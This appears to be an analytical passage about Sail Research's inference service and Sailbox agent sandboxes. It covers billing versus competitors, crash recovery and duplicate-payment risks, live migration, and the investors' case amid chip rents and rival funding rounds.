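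Sail Research (2026) wrote in its July press release that existing products make developers reserve fixed resources and pay for every second of the reservation, but a table it published the same day listed Vercel and Cloudflare as billing for active processor time. In November, Sail Research still described Modal and E2B as billing for "full reservation". That is wrong for Modal but right for E2B, which charges for what the customer allocates, according to its *How do I calculate the price of a sandbox?*

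Billing for active use can cost more than billing for all the time a sandbox is open. One example in the *Sandbox Pricing Calculator* assumes 50,000 hours of use, 4 vCPUs, 8 GB of memory and processors that are busy half the time. Vercel, which bills for active processor time, costs $21,280. Freestyle, which bills for the whole time a sandbox is open, costs $13,224 because its rates are much lower.

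Sail's real advantages are its rates and its usage-based billing for memory. Memory is often the larger part of an agent's bill, because a waiting program uses hardly any processor time but stays in memory. In Vercel's example of a two-hour task that keeps its processors 10% busy, memory accounts for 68 cents of the 88-cent bill. Among the services in Sail's September comparison, Amazon's AgentCore also bills memory by use, but its sandboxes can run for only eight hours.

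Sail's claim to be more than 70% cheaper than other providers applies only to processor time. Sail's memory rate is 11% lower than Cloudflare's and 67% lower than Modal's. Sail Research's *Sailbox Pricing* listed disk space in September at $0.0007 per GB-hour, about six times the April price, while Daytona charges $0.000108 after the first 5 GB. In the example above, storing 10 GB of files would add 17 cents to Sail's 37-cent bill and about one cent to Daytona's, but Sail would still be far cheaper overall.

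Sail is a poor choice for very short jobs. A three-second start adds 30% to a ten-second test, though it hardly matters to an agent that runs all day. On the Free plan, Sail also charges one cent for each new Sailbox, the same price as 40 minutes of full use of one vCPU. Creating 10,000 Sailboxes would cost $100 before any work is done. The $250-a-month Pro plan waives this fee.

### What counts as active

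A Sailbox costs little while it is awake but idle and nothing while it is asleep, apart from any shared storage attached to it. When a Sailbox goes to sleep, Sail saves the whole machine, including its memory, and frees the hardware. By default, this happens after 30 idle seconds. A command or network request wakes the Sailbox, which takes a few seconds. Customers can set the idle time anywhere from one second to an hour, or turn automatic sleep off.

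How often an agent's Sailbox sleeps depends on where the agent's own program runs. If the program runs elsewhere and only sends commands to the Sailbox, the machine can sleep between commands. With the default setting, though, a Sailbox that receives a command every ten seconds never sleeps. Slow inference makes the gaps between commands longer, so Sail's two products work well together.

Sleep is harder to arrange if the program runs inside the Sailbox. Sail keeps a machine awake while it has an outbound connection open to another service, and a program waiting for a model's reply normally has one. Sail's July press release says that Sailboxes can sleep during calls to Sail's own inference service. A background request would make this possible, because the program can close the connection, set an alarm to wake the machine, and check for the answer later. An agent that uses another company's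 model in the ordinary way would probably keep its Sailbox awake, though this costs little, since two gigabytes of memory cost 1.6 cents an hour.

Sail has also changed how it measures use. In September, it sampled each machine about every 15 seconds and counted only memory that wasn't available for other programs. It now samples every second and includes the file cache, the copies of recently used files that Linux keeps in spare memory. An agent that searches a large codebase could fill several gigabytes with cached files that its programs don't need to keep in memory. Sail gradually releases the parts of the cache that the machine has stopped reading, but such an agent may still cost more to run than it would have under the September rule.

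### Four machines build a copy of Redis

In its published test of the Sailbox, Sail had four machines write a copy of Redis in the programming language Rust. Redis is a widely used database that keeps its data in memory, and the copy had to accept the same network commands. Sail supplied test cases and speed benchmarks. Each machine ran OpenCode, an open-source coding agent, with the model GLM-5 on Sail's inference service.

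Each machine had one vCPU, 2 GB of memory and 16 GB of disk, and ran for 27.5 hours. Together they ran for 110 processor-hours. Sail counted 64 of those as active and billed $3.65. It estimated that Daytona would have charged about $9.30.

Sail's lower rates alone would have cut the bill for all 110 hours from $9.30 to about $6.24, a factor of 1.5. Not charging for idle time cut it further to $3.65, another factor of 1.7.

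In an earlier version of the same post, Sail Research charged $0.075 per vCPU-hour, three times the rate in the later version, and the run cost $6.85. Billing for all 110 hours would have cost about $11.74, more than at Daytona, so the whole saving came from active billing. Sail then cut the price without changing the date on the post. By July the rate was $0.015, a fifth of the original. At September's rates, the run would cost no more than about $2.70, over a quarter of it for disk space.

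The "active" hours in this test measured how long the machines were awake, not how hard their processors worked. Sail counted exactly two gigabyte-hours of memory for each active processor-hour, which matches the full size of the machine. The machines were awake 58% of the time, which seems to conflict with Sail's statement in the same post that agents spend most of their time waiting, although some waits may have been too short for a machine to go to sleep.

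Sail listed no price for Modal, Vercel or E2B, saying their sandboxes couldn't run long enough. But a single pause would have let an E2B sandbox continue past its 24-hour limit. If the customer had paused it during all the idle hours, E2B would have charged about $5.31 at the rates in Sail's table, plus its monthly subscription. The $5.31 is 45% more than Sail's price, a much smaller gap than the one between Sail and Daytona.

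The sandboxes were probably a small part of the project's cost. Sail didn't publish what it spent on the model, but at its November prices the 100-turn task described earlier costs $2.94 with GLM-5.3 on flex, nearly as much as all four machines. The $5.65 saved compared with Daytona would pay for about two such tasks.

Sail wrote that the machines "successfully built" the program but didn't say how many of the test cases the copy passed, how fast it ran compared with Redis, or whether anyone else could inspect the code. The run is reasonable evidence that Sailboxes can keep an agent working for more than a day, but it provides little evidence of what the agent achieved in that time.

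### Recovery after a crash

Over a long enough run, some physical machine will fail. In the April design, Sail regularly saved a snapshot, a copy of the virtual machine's entire state. After a failure, it restored the latest snapshot on another machine and replayed every command that had run since that snapshot. This is called "at least once" execution because no command is lost, though some may run twice.

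Running a command twice is harmless if it has the same result each time and affects only the sandbox. An agent that recompiles a program, for example, gets the same program. Repeating an action that affects the outside world is more dangerous.

Suppose Sail takes a snapshot at 12:00. At 12:03 the agent runs a command that sends a supplier $500, and the payment company accepts the payment. At 12:04 the physical machine fails. Sail restores the 12:00 snapshot, which predates the payment, and replays the command, so the supplier receives a total of $1,000.

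Sail advised taking a manual checkpoint, a snapshot the customer requests, immediately after any such command. With a checkpoint at 12:03, the restored machine would have a record of the payment and Sail wouldn't repeat it. However, a checkpoint takes about a second, and a crash after the payment but before the checkpoint finished would still cause a duplicate payment. This is very unlikely. If a machine fails once a month on average, the chance of a failure is about 1 in 2.6 million in a given second, compared with about 1 in 14,000 in a given three minutes. A checkpoint taken only before the payment wouldn't help, since Sail would replay everything after the checkpoint, including the payment.

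Sail also said it could pass outgoing traffic through a network proxy, a go-between outside the virtual machine, so that such operations would take effect exactly once, but it didn't explain how. The obvious design is for the proxy to record each request and its answer. When the replayed command sends the payment request again, the proxy would return the recorded answer without contacting the payment company.

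This would work at 12:04, but it can fail in other situations. The proxy has to recognize the second request as a repeat, which is difficult if the request contains the current time or a new random number. A replayed agent may also split the payment in two or choose another supplier, because a language model can give a different answer to the same prompt. And if the proxy itself fails after forwarding the payment but before recording the response, it will have no record of whether the money was sent.

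The payment company can prevent double charges more dependably. Lecture slides from UT Austin give the example of Stripe, which accepts a unique key with each charge so that a retry doesn't charge twice. Sail accepts a similar key with each model request. A program that picks a random key at 12:03 would pick a different one during the replay, so it should choose the key, take a checkpoint and then pay. The replayed command will then use the saved key.

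Sail Research's later documentation, *Errors*, describes a more cautious rule for commands interrupted by a crash. The Sailbox recovers automatically, but the customer's program receives an error. The command may have run only partly, its output is lost, and running it again repeats any effects it already had. The error gives the customer a chance to check with the payment company before trying again. This is safer than an automatic replay, but it leaves developers with some of the work that Sail had promised in April to handle for them.

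Sail also accepts such a key with each command, according to Sail Research's *Run a command*. The key prevents a command from running twice when only the connection to Sail fails, but it doesn't prevent a second payment if the machine is lost after the first went out.

Even without replay, an agent could make the same payment twice. Sail now takes automatic snapshots every few minutes and restores the most recent completed one after a failure. An agent whose program runs inside the Sailbox also returns to that moment. If the machine fails after the payment command finishes but before the next snapshot, the restored agent will have no record of the payment and might decide to pay again. A manual checkpoint after the payment still helps, as does a key based on something permanent, such as the invoice number.

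Sail's promise to preserve running programs has also had exceptions. In September, Sail Research's *Lifecycle* warned that any Sailbox might resume "cold", with its files intact but nothing running, and told developers to write code that could handle this. A later version of the page drops the general warning, but some upgrades still restart the machine, including automatic ones for Sailboxes whose software has become too old. An agent that runs for weeks should therefore record its progress on disk.

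### Moving a machine while it runs

A snapshot helps after an unexpected failure. When Sail knows that a physical machine is about to become unavailable or is becoming overloaded, it can use live migration to move the Sailboxes elsewhere without stopping their programs. Sail Research's *Performing live migrations of massive VMs at scale* explains the method and credits it for the low prices.

Network connections are the first obstacle to moving a running virtual machine. A connection runs between two fixed addresses, and a machine that moves to another computer gets a new address, which would cut off anyone connected to it. Sail therefore splits each connection into two. The outside party connects to a proxy that never moves, and the proxy connects to a small helper program inside the Sailbox that passes the data on. To the agent, every connection seems to come from the helper, which moves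 with it. During a migration, the proxy stores incoming data and delivers it when the Sailbox is running again. The proxy also wakes sleeping Sailboxes, adds credentials to requests and blocks forbidden addresses.

The next problem is moving the machine's memory, which can be large. Sail first saved the whole machine to S3, Amazon's storage service, and downloaded it to the new computer. At 10 gigabits per second, 64 GB would take about 50 seconds to upload and another 50 to download, and the agent would be frozen throughout.

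Sail now starts the machine on the new computer almost immediately, with most of its memory missing. It works as follows:

1. The old computer saves the Sailbox's state to its own disk and begins copying it to S3 in the background.
2. The new computer starts the Sailbox with a minimal part of that state.
3. When a program needs a piece of memory that hasn't arrived, Linux pauses the program and alerts Sail's software.
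4. The software fetches the piece from the old computer, or from S3 if the old computer no longer responds.

The agent therefore waits only for the memory it needs at that moment. A program that has 64 GB in memory but is working with 1 GB can continue running long before the rest has loaded.

The size of each piece, called a page, greatly affects how long fetching takes. Sail first used 4 KB pages and then switched to 2 MB. One gigabyte is about 262,000 small pages or 512 large ones. If the program requested one page at a time and each request took half a millisecond, the requests alone would add more than two minutes with small pages and about a quarter of a second with large ones. With large pages, however, the new computer fetches 2 MB even when the program needs only a few bytes.

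Sail also limits how much memory it has to move. Each Sailbox starts small and gains memory as it runs, with a few gigabytes kept ready ahead of demand. When programs free memory, the Sailbox returns it within seconds. Sailboxes run on Firecracker, Amazon's open-source software for small virtual machines, which Sail has configured to add and remove memory this way.

This flexibility lets Sail fit more customers on each computer. Suppose a computer has 256 GB of memory. If each customer reserved 8 GB to be safe, only 32 sandboxes would fit. If sandboxes use 2 GB on average and Sail leaves a quarter of the memory free for growth, 96 fit, so three times as many customers pay for the same hardware. The risk is that many sandboxes grow at once. If each of the 96 needed another gigabyte, the computer would be 32 GB short. Sail handles this by moving some sandboxes to other computers. A provider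 that couldn't do so would have to leave much more memory empty.

### Running on borrowed machines

Live migration also lets Sail run Sailboxes on spot capacity. If Sail loses a spot machine during a model call, it can run the call again. But a Sailbox may hold days of an agent's work, so Sail has to move it to another machine before the owner takes the spot machine back.

Cloud providers give little notice before they reclaim spot machines. Amazon, for example, gives two minutes. Sending 512 GB of memory over a 25-gigabit-per-second connection would take about 164 seconds, which is too long. Sail therefore saves copies in the background while the Sailboxes run, so at the end it has to send only the memory that has changed since the last copy. If that is a tenth of the total, it takes about 16 seconds. Sail says it can empty a machine well within the warning period, but it hasn't published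 measurements or said how much of its fleet is spot capacity.

Live migration can't help if a computer fails without warning, because the old computer can no longer supply the memory that Sail hadn't yet copied to S3. Sail then has to restore from the last snapshot, with the risks described above.

To show that the system works, Sail ran a Minecraft server in a Sailbox and forced it to move every two minutes. The test is demanding in one respect because players keep their connections open and notice any pause. Sail says the server kept working through dozens of moves, with a few seconds of lag around each one. Its caption describes this as "no user downtime", which is generous, because players would notice that lag.

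The demonstration is good evidence that connections survive planned moves. It is weaker evidence for the claim by Sail's engineers that they can move hundreds of gigabytes, because Sail didn't say how much memory the server used, how many people were playing or how long the worst pause lasted. The old computer was also presumably still running after each move, and a spot machine that disappears partway through would be a harder test.

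Sail expects to move a Sailbox at most a few times a day in ordinary use. Four moves of five seconds each would take 20 seconds of an agent's day, or about 0.02%. That would be a problem for few unattended jobs, but a person typing into a Sailbox might find the delay irritating, and a program with a two-second connection timeout could report a failure.

Moves are more awkward for agents running speed tests. In the Redis task, the agents had benchmarks that measured their program's speed. If a move interrupted one, fast code would look slow, and the agent might spend hours trying to fix a problem that didn't exist. Sail's fleet also contains different kinds of hardware, so results from before and after a move may not be comparable. An agent doing this work should repeat its measurements and, when comparing two versions of a program, run them close together in time.

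## The investors' case and the objections to it

Kleiner Perkins and Theory Ventures both published their reasons for investing when Sail announced the round. Combined with what Aditya Naganath, the Kleiner Perkins partner, told Lazarus, their argument comes to five claims:

1. Agents will use most of the tokens.
2. Most of that work can wait.
3. Open-weight models are good enough to do it.
4. A system built for this work can serve it more cheaply than a general one.
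5. The cost advantage will last, and Sail can earn a profit from it.

The argument holds only if all five claims are true. If an investor gave each claim an 80% chance, assuming the earlier ones were true, the argument would have about a one in three chance of being right. Those odds are acceptable for a venture capital firm, which expects a few very successful investments to pay for the rest.

### Agents will use most of the tokens

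Kleiner Perkins wrote that inference was already a market of more than $100 billion and that agents accounted for much of its growth. Naganath told Lazarus he believed the market would become ten or even a hundred times bigger. By August, agents on OpenRouter were using several times as many tokens as people. According to Tom's Hardware's *Frontier AI faces pricing reckoning as token volume explodes 25-fold* (2026), token use grew more than 25-fold in a year as capable models became cheaper.

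Spending is less certain to grow as fast. Companies had begun to cap their budgets, which Kleiner Perkins took as a sign of unmet demand, but a cap may also mean that a company has decided not to pay more. In that case, agents will use more tokens only as tokens get cheaper, and the market will grow much less in dollars than in tokens.

Sail could do well even then. If a customer with a fixed budget of $1 million moves to Sail because its tokens cost a third as much, the customer gets three times the tokens and Sail gets the $1 million that another company would have received. A company of Sail's size can grow for years by taking business from others. But Naganath's hopes for a hundredfold larger market do require people to spend more.

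### Most of that work can wait

Tunguz predicted that the vast majority of tokens would go through a queue. His own firm had run ten agents on one task for hours, which he found very productive but too expensive to keep up. He expects other companies to have agents scan codebases overnight, fill in every row of a customer database and process every document, none of which requires an answer within seconds.

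His figure for how much customers save by waiting is misleading, though. He wrote that a customer who waits two minutes for a code review instead of two seconds pays six times less for "the same token". His footnote shows that he compared GLM-5.1 on Sail with Anthropic's Haiku 4.5, and only on input tokens. The two models would have different prices even if both answered immediately. At Sail's November prices, choosing flex over asap for GLM-5.3 cut the bill by a factor of 2.2.

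Many customers whose work could wait may also prefer not to wait. When Modal raised money in May, it listed low-latency inference first among its plans for what to build next, and one of its customers, the customer-support company Decagon, needed responses in under a second to keep conversations natural. Sail has since made its default service faster. No company has published the share of agents' tokens that customers choose to send through a slow service, so there is less evidence for this claim than for the growth in agents' token use.

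Customers could become more willing to rearrange their work to save money as their bills grow. Flex saves $4.80 on the 100-turn Kimi task described earlier, and few people would rearrange their work for that amount. A company that ran a thousand such tasks every night would save about $1.75 million a year.

### Open-weight models are good enough

Sail can't run Claude or GPT-6 Astra, because their developers haven't published the parameters. It therefore can't handle jobs that need one of the best closed models.

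Tom's Hardware reported September scores on the Intelligence Index of Artificial Analysis, a company that tests models. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 scored 66, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol 61, and the open-weight Kimi K3 a little over 60. On this measure, Kimi K3 was nearly six points behind the leader and about level with Sol, which OpenAI had announced less than three months earlier, on 26 June (Woolf, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic cut their LLM prices by up to 80%*). These scores are only a rough guide to the gap in December, because GPT-6 Astra also reached customers in September and Sail now sells the newer Kimi K3.1 Pro.

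A small difference in accuracy between models can matter a great deal in a long run. Suppose a job has 100 steps and a mistake in any of them ruins the result. A model that gets each step right 99.5% of the time will succeed 61% of the time, while one that gets each step right 99% of the time will succeed only 37% of the time. Real agents fail less often than this because they can notice and correct some of their mistakes, but a weaker model is also worse at noticing them.

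Some kinds of work tolerate the gap much better:

- **Reading many documents separately.** A mistake affects one document. Sail describes deep research as a task that rewards "tenacity and scale over raw intelligence", and in its BrowseComp-Plus test a cheap open-weight model handled 99% of the tokens.
- **Work that a program can check.** If a cheap model fixes a bug half the time and the tests can recognize a correct fix, three independent attempts will produce at least one 87.5% of the time. At a sixth of the price, those three attempts cost half as much as one by the expensive model. The real gain is smaller, because a model often fails the same way twice.
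- **Suggestions for a person to review.** Detail.dev's bug reports and Jack & Jill's job matches are of this kind. A bad suggestion wastes a few minutes.

A weaker model is a poor choice for an agent that makes payments, changes a system people are using, or makes early design decisions that constrain everything that follows.

Customers have been moving towards open-weight models, at least for some of their work. TechCentral.ie's *Open weight models process majority of AI tokens for the first time* gives figures from Vercel, which runs a gateway that passes developers' requests to many models. Open-weight models handled 13% of the gateway's tokens in April and 56% in August. But they accounted for only 14% of the spending in August, so a token from a closed model cost almost eight times as much on average. Anthropic alone received 64% of the spending.

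Sail has to compete with the closed labs' cheaper models as well as their best ones, because a lab can use a cheaper model to keep customers who want to save money. According to the same figures, nine in ten teams that had been using Claude Fable 5 cut back on it in August, and more of them switched to Anthropic's Opus 5, at about half the price, than to any other model.

Custom and further-trained models account for 30% to 50% of model spending at the leading application companies, according to Baseten, which charges customers to run such models. If that's roughly right, companies are willing to spend substantial sums on open-weight models once they have adapted them to a particular job.

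### A specialized system is cheaper

Kleiner Perkins expects inference to split into platforms for different kinds of work. "Being specific and purpose-built should win out in the long run," Naganath told Lazarus. This view has a sound technical basis, since agents have long histories and reuse nearly all of their input. SemiAnalysis' *InferenceX Research* also describes serving agents as a separate systems problem.

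But a general company can run separate groups of machines for chat and agents, with different settings for each. Some of the best published results for agent workloads came from vLLM, which anyone can use for free. Sail's engine also builds on open-source software, according to The Next Web. Specialization will protect Sail only if it involves something a rival can't get by changing its settings.

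Kleiner Perkins thinks Sail's advantage could come from the software that decides where each piece of work runs. The firm expects agents' work to spread over several kinds of chip, with no single system best for every phase. Sail has been working in that direction, and in September it published posts on speeding up Intel's Gaudi 3 and Google's TPU v6e, two alternatives to Nvidia's GPUs. Writing software for less popular chips takes a lot of skilled work, and a rival with enough Nvidia chips has little reason to do it. Such software therefore seems a better source of advantage than large batches. Sail has also given away HTDYM, its internal tool for predicting how a model will perform on different hardware, so it evidently doesn't regard that part as a secret.

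Tunguz described a different kind of routing, in which Sail picks the cheapest capable model for each task. According to Sail's documentation, however, the customer specifies the model. In November, Baseten launched Grid, which sends requests to different models by difficulty, Inc. Russia reported. Baseten, a much larger company than Sail, also launched agent sandboxes that month, so it now sells versions of both things that Sail's investors expected Sail to be known for.

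### Together AI and a shared investor

Together AI sells inference and rents out Nvidia GPUs. It raised $800 million in July at a valuation of $8.3 billion, as Latham & Watkins (2026), the law firm that advised it, confirmed. Kleiner Perkins invested in its $102 million Series A in 2023, according to The Next Web's *Together AI raises 800 million dollars in Series C*.

Naganath told Lazarus that Together and Sail don't conflict, because Together has the interactive, chat-based market and Sail has long-running agents. That was doubtful even in June. Together's customers include Cognition, a leading maker of agents whose Devin works as an autonomous software engineer. Cognition was also buying from Modal and Baseten, which are general companies like Together, and apparently saw no need to stay with one supplier. Sail has also made the distinction less clear by selling to chat developers.

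Naganath's division is more convincing as a description of priorities. Together has large customers who need fast answers, and it may not want to rebuild its system for customers who can wait. But the division wouldn't stop Together from offering slow inference if it turned out to be very profitable.

Tri Dao, the Together chief scientist who invested in Sail, was probably in a good position to judge Movva's work at Together. His investment is a point in favour of the founders, but it is weak evidence about the market, since someone who already depends on Together's success might buy a small stake in a rival as insurance.

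Kleiner Perkins also joined Modal's $750 million round in October, according to *Modal Labs*, a profile by the private-company research firm Sacra. Modal sells fast inference, batch jobs and sandboxes on one platform. Redpoint, another of Sail's investors, had helped lead Modal's previous round in May. Both firms can profit from growth in inference whether specialized or general companies win, so their investments are better evidence for that growth than for specialization.

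### Competition from the labs

Lazarus suggested that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google might be a larger threat than Together, because they are building their own inference infrastructure and could turn what Sail sells into a commodity. They can do this without serving open-weight models, by making their own small models cheap enough that customers stop looking elsewhere.

OpenAI did this on 30 July, when it cut the price of GPT-5.6 Luna by 80%. Luna now costs $0.20 per million input tokens, $0.02 per million cached ones and $1.20 per million output tokens. For the token counts of the 100-turn task:

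| | Cost of the task |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna before the cut | $5.80 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna after the cut | $1.16 |
| GLM-5.3 on Sail, asap | $6.48 |
| GLM-5.3 on Sail, flex | $2.94 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash on Sail, asap | $0.39 |

Before its price cut, Luna cost twice as much as GLM on flex. It now costs less than half as much, and users don't have to wait. GLM may finish the job in fewer turns, and DeepSeek on Sail is still much cheaper than either. Woolf points out that without the cut, Luna would have compared unfavorably with DeepSeek V4 Pro in OpenAI's own chart of quality against cost per task. Open-weight models probably helped force the price down, but the companies that run them won't necessarily benefit.

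The labs also have a reason to leave cheap bulk work to others. In the first half of September, OpenAI's two most expensive models accounted for 27% of its tokens on Vercel's gateway and 71% of the spending. A lab short of chips earns more by using them for models like these. Still, Luna's price suggests that OpenAI is willing to compete for the cheap work.

### Token prices and chip rents

When Lazarus asked about this competition, Movva replied that token prices had been flat or rising for six months and that demand for computing was growing faster than supply.

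The part of Movva's claim about token prices was roughly defensible in June but didn't hold for long. In the Ramp data described earlier, the average price that American businesses paid peaked in March and then began to fall. On Vercel's gateway, the average fell in June, July and August, including by 23.2% in August. By 22 October, Phillips (2026) was reporting in *The AI boom has a new complication* that token prices had tumbled and that investors had reason to ask how strong the boom was.

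However, an average can fall without any company cutting its prices. If closed models cost 7.8 times as much per token as open-weight ones throughout, the shift to open-weight models on Vercel's gateway between April and August would by itself have lowered the average by 42%. That kind of fall is good for Sail because it comes from customers choosing the models Sail sells. Among heavy users, with over 10 million tokens in each of those last two months, the median cost per token fell by a more modest 7.6%, according to TechCentral.ie. Luna's price cut is more worrying for Sail because OpenAI charged less for the same model.

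Chip rents have moved in the opposite direction, and Movva was right about them. The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz published an analysis of data from Ornn, which tracks rental prices. Two news reports on the analysis agree on the direction of the change but give different amounts: Asianet Newsable's *NVDA Stock Ticks Higher Overnight*, and an October article on the Russian site iXBT, *ИИ возвращает в строй старые видеокарты Nvidia* (2026). The last column shows the cloud company Nebius's hourly prices, from Asianet Newsable's *NBIS Stock Rallies As Neocloud Operator Hikes Prices*.

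| Nvidia chip | Rise since January (Asianet) | Rise since January (iXBT) | Nebius price, before and after 1 October |
|---|---|---|---|
| H200 | 160% | 143% | $4.50, $5.40 |
| B200 | 120% | 111% | $7.15, $8.50 |
| H100 | 35% | 54% | $3.85, $4.50 |
| A100 | Some | 9% | – |

iXBT may have confused two measures. Its highest and lowest figures match the range that Asianet gives for something else, namely how far rents were above what normal depreciation would predict.

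The rise began only in April and May, after rents for the H100 and B200 had fallen in the first quarter to about 23% below their January level. Prices also vary a lot between sellers. In mid-October, EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026) put the H100 at $2.74 an hour in transactions and $3.53 in advertisements.

Falling token prices and rising chip rents reduce the profit margins of any company that leases chips and sells tokens. Suppose a company has a gross margin of 45%, so it spends 55 cents on computing for each dollar of sales. If its prices fall by a fifth and its rents rise by a fifth, it spends 66 cents for every 80 cents of sales, and its margin drops to 17.5%. To get back to 45%, it has to produce 50% more tokens on every chip.

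Sail's founders are good at finding improvements of that size, but rivals find them too and often share them. Modal, for example, employs engineers who contribute to the open-source projects vLLM and SGLang. When every company gets 50% more from its chips, prices fall and Sail is no further ahead than before. The Next Web made a similar objection in June, calling efficiency a moving target.

### Spare computers during a shortage

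Movva's argument about scarcity seems to conflict with Sail's reliance on spare computers. If demand is outgrowing supply, owners will probably have few spare machines and want them back more often.

Other companies were having trouble finding computing capacity in 2026. Seetharaman reported for Reuters in May that it had become more expensive and harder to find, and that Modal was using 13 cloud companies, up from five a year earlier. Modal's chief executive had never heard of some of them before. Newcomer's *Booming AI Revenues Boost Inference Startups to Decacorn Status* adds that inference startups compete for chips with OpenAI and Anthropic, which buy enormous numbers.

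A shortage of computing power can coexist with spare capacity for two reasons. Demand varies over the day, so a data centre that is full at noon may have idle machines at 3 a.m. The shortage is also worse for some chips than for others. Renting an H200 costs more than twice what it did in January, while renting an A100 costs only slightly more. If Sail can get good results from A100s, TPUs or Gaudi chips, it can avoid competing for the scarcest chips. Its September posts fit this explanation, although Sail hasn't said how much of its traffic runs on these alternatives.

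A shortage also makes efficient software more valuable. If Sail gets twice as many tokens from a chip as a rival does, it saves $1.50 for every hour the rival rents at $3, and $3 if the rent doubles. So a shortage increases Sail's advantage from software but reduces its advantage from cheap machines.

The more serious problem is that, if the investors are right, work that can wait will grow enough to use up the spare capacity. Suppose companies own 100 machines and interactive work keeps an average of 60 busy, which leaves the equivalent of 40 for work that can wait. Spare machines cost $1.50 an hour and ordinary ones $3. As long as the work that can wait needs no more than 40 machines, it can run at half price. If it grows to need 80, the other 40 have to be ordinary machines, and the average cost rises to $2.25 an hour. The discount shrinks from 50% to 25%, even if the owners of the spare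 machines never raise their prices, though they probably would.

If most tokens go through a queue, queued work can't run only on the capacity that interactive work leaves unused. Sail would need to lease or own machines for it like any other company, and its advantage would have to come from batching, scheduling and software.

### Why low prices do not show low costs

Sail publishes its prices but not its costs, so outsiders can't tell whether it is selling at a loss. A startup with $80 million can do that for a long time, and at Sail's volume the losses might be quite small. If it handles two trillion tokens a week, the smallest number that fits "trillions", and loses five cents on every million, it would lose $5.2 million a year. At ten times the volume it would lose $52 million a year, so Sail couldn't keep selling at that loss while growing quickly.

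Accepting a thinner profit margin may not fully explain Sail's low prices. Sacra estimates gross margins of about 45% at Together AI and about 50% at Fireworks AI, another inference company, which is aiming for 60%. Typical subscription software earns more than 70%. A company with Fireworks' costs could charge half as much as Fireworks and break even on computing, but Sail's asap price for the DeepSeek V4.1 Flash task is 64% lower than Fireworks'. Sail must have lower costs or be losing money on the task, unless Fireworks makes an unusually high margin on that model. This is possible, because Sacra's estimate is an average over all of Fireworks' business, and at least one company on OpenRouter charges almost as little as Sail.

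Sail's price changes don't settle the matter either. It cut its asap price for the newest GLM model while chip rents were mostly rising. The cut could reflect greater efficiency, cheaper chips, high initial margins or a decision to lose money to grow.

Investors have worried about margins throughout the industry. Newcomer reported that Baseten, Fireworks and Modal all lease their computing power, sell fairly similar products and risk losing customers to whoever is cheapest that day. One sceptical investor complained that venture capitalists were valuing companies at a multiple of revenue and "assuming the margin doesn't matter". But Newcomer's main point was that these worries were fading as revenue grew. Deedy Das of Menlo Ventures, which has invested in both Fireworks and Modal, said the companies' revenue momentum was hard to deny.

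Easy switching helps Sail at first because developers can try it by changing a few lines of code, but they can leave just as easily. Sailboxes may hold customers better, because moving weeks of an agent's files and running programs to another company takes more effort. If so, Sail might reasonably sell inference at a thin margin to bring in customers for its sandboxes. Sandboxes can bring in substantial revenue. Sacra estimates that Modal's reached $300 million in annualized revenue by October, about 30% of the company's total.

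### Comparable deals in 2026

Investors valued Sail's larger competitors far more highly than Sail during the year. The valuations are post-money, except for Sail's and Baseten's, where the sources don't specify whether the figure is pre-money or post-money.

| Company | What it sells | Deal | Valuation or price |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parasail | Inference and training on chips pooled from many suppliers | $32 million, April | Not published |
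| Eigen AI | Techniques for running open-weight models faster | Sale to Nebius, May | $643 million |
| Sail | Inference and sandboxes for long-running agents | $80 million, June | $450 million |
| Together AI | GPU rental and inference | $800 million, July | $8.3 billion |
| Fireworks AI | Inference and further training of open-weight models | $1.505 billion, July | $17.5 billion |
| Modal | Inference, sandboxes, training and batch jobs | $355 million, May | $4.65 billion |
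| | | $750 million, October | $15.75 billion |
| Baseten | Inference, mainly for customers' own versions of models | $1.5 billion, June | $11 billion and $13 billion |
| | | $3 billion, December | $26 billion and $30 billion |

Fireworks' figures come from its law firm Orrick's *Fireworks AI Closes Over $1.5 Billion in Series D Funding* (2026). For Modal's October round, the amount comes from Bernhardsson's *Modal crosses $1B in Annualized Run Rate and raises $750M Series D* (2026), and the valuation from Stanciuc's *Modal raises $750M at $15.75bn valuation as run rate tops $1bn* (2026). Bloomberg first reported Baseten's December round, and PYMNTS's *AI Inference Startup Baseten Raises $3 Billion* (2026) relays that report.

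A headline valuation is often the highest price that any investor paid. Baseten's rounds have two valuations because investors bought in two stages, at different prices. Modal's May round worked the same way, and Seetharaman reported that the first group had bought at a valuation of only $2.5 billion.

Modal is the best comparison for Sail because it sells both inference and sandboxes and publishes its revenue. In May, Modal's valuation was about 15 times its annualized revenue of just over $300 million. At the same multiple, Sail's $450 million valuation would imply about $29 million in annual revenue. If Sail was handling two trillion tokens a week in June, it would have needed to earn 28 cents per million tokens to reach that figure. With the mix of tokens in the 100-turn task, GLM-5.2 brought in about 13 cents per million on flex in July and 42 cents on asap, while smaller models brought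 in much less. Relative to its sales, Sail was probably more expensive than Modal at that volume, but may have been cheaper at five trillion tokens a week. Investors in Sail were taking a greater risk at either volume, because Modal had already reached hundreds of millions of dollars in annualized revenue.

Parasail is closer to Sail in size and strategy. It combines its own GPUs with those of many suppliers, concentrates on cost and sells to agent developers. According to Parasail's *Touring Capital and Kindred Ventures co-lead $32M round* (2026), the company was processing more than 500 billion tokens a day in April, or 3.5 trillion a week. That is at least comparable to Sail's volume two months later, yet Parasail had raised $42 million in total, about half as much as Sail. Either Sail's investors saw something better in its technology and founders, or the price of such companies rose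 quickly that spring. Parasail's existence also weakens the idea that nobody else had noticed the opportunity.

The Eigen AI deal was different because Nebius bought the whole company. Eigen's founders came from a well-known MIT laboratory, and the company specialized in making chips run open-weight models more efficiently. Bloomberg's *Cloud Provider Nebius Agrees to Buy AI Startup for $643 Million* (2026) reports that Nebius paid about $98 million in cash and the rest in 3.8 million of its own shares. Nebius wanted the technology for Token Factory, its service for running open-weight models. Nebius co-founder Roman Chernin said of the deal that AI developers were living in a "capacity-scarcity world", according to Edge Infrastructure Review's *Nebius acquires Eigen AI to eliminate AI inference bottlenecks*.

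A company that owns many chips gains more from efficient software than a startup that leases a few, because it can apply each improvement to its whole fleet. Sail's investors might therefore get their money back by selling Sail to such a company, even if Sail never earned much by itself. A sale at $643 million, the price Nebius paid for Eigen, would bring them a modest profit. But Nebius paid 85% of that in shares, and a buyer whose shares had fallen might offer much less.
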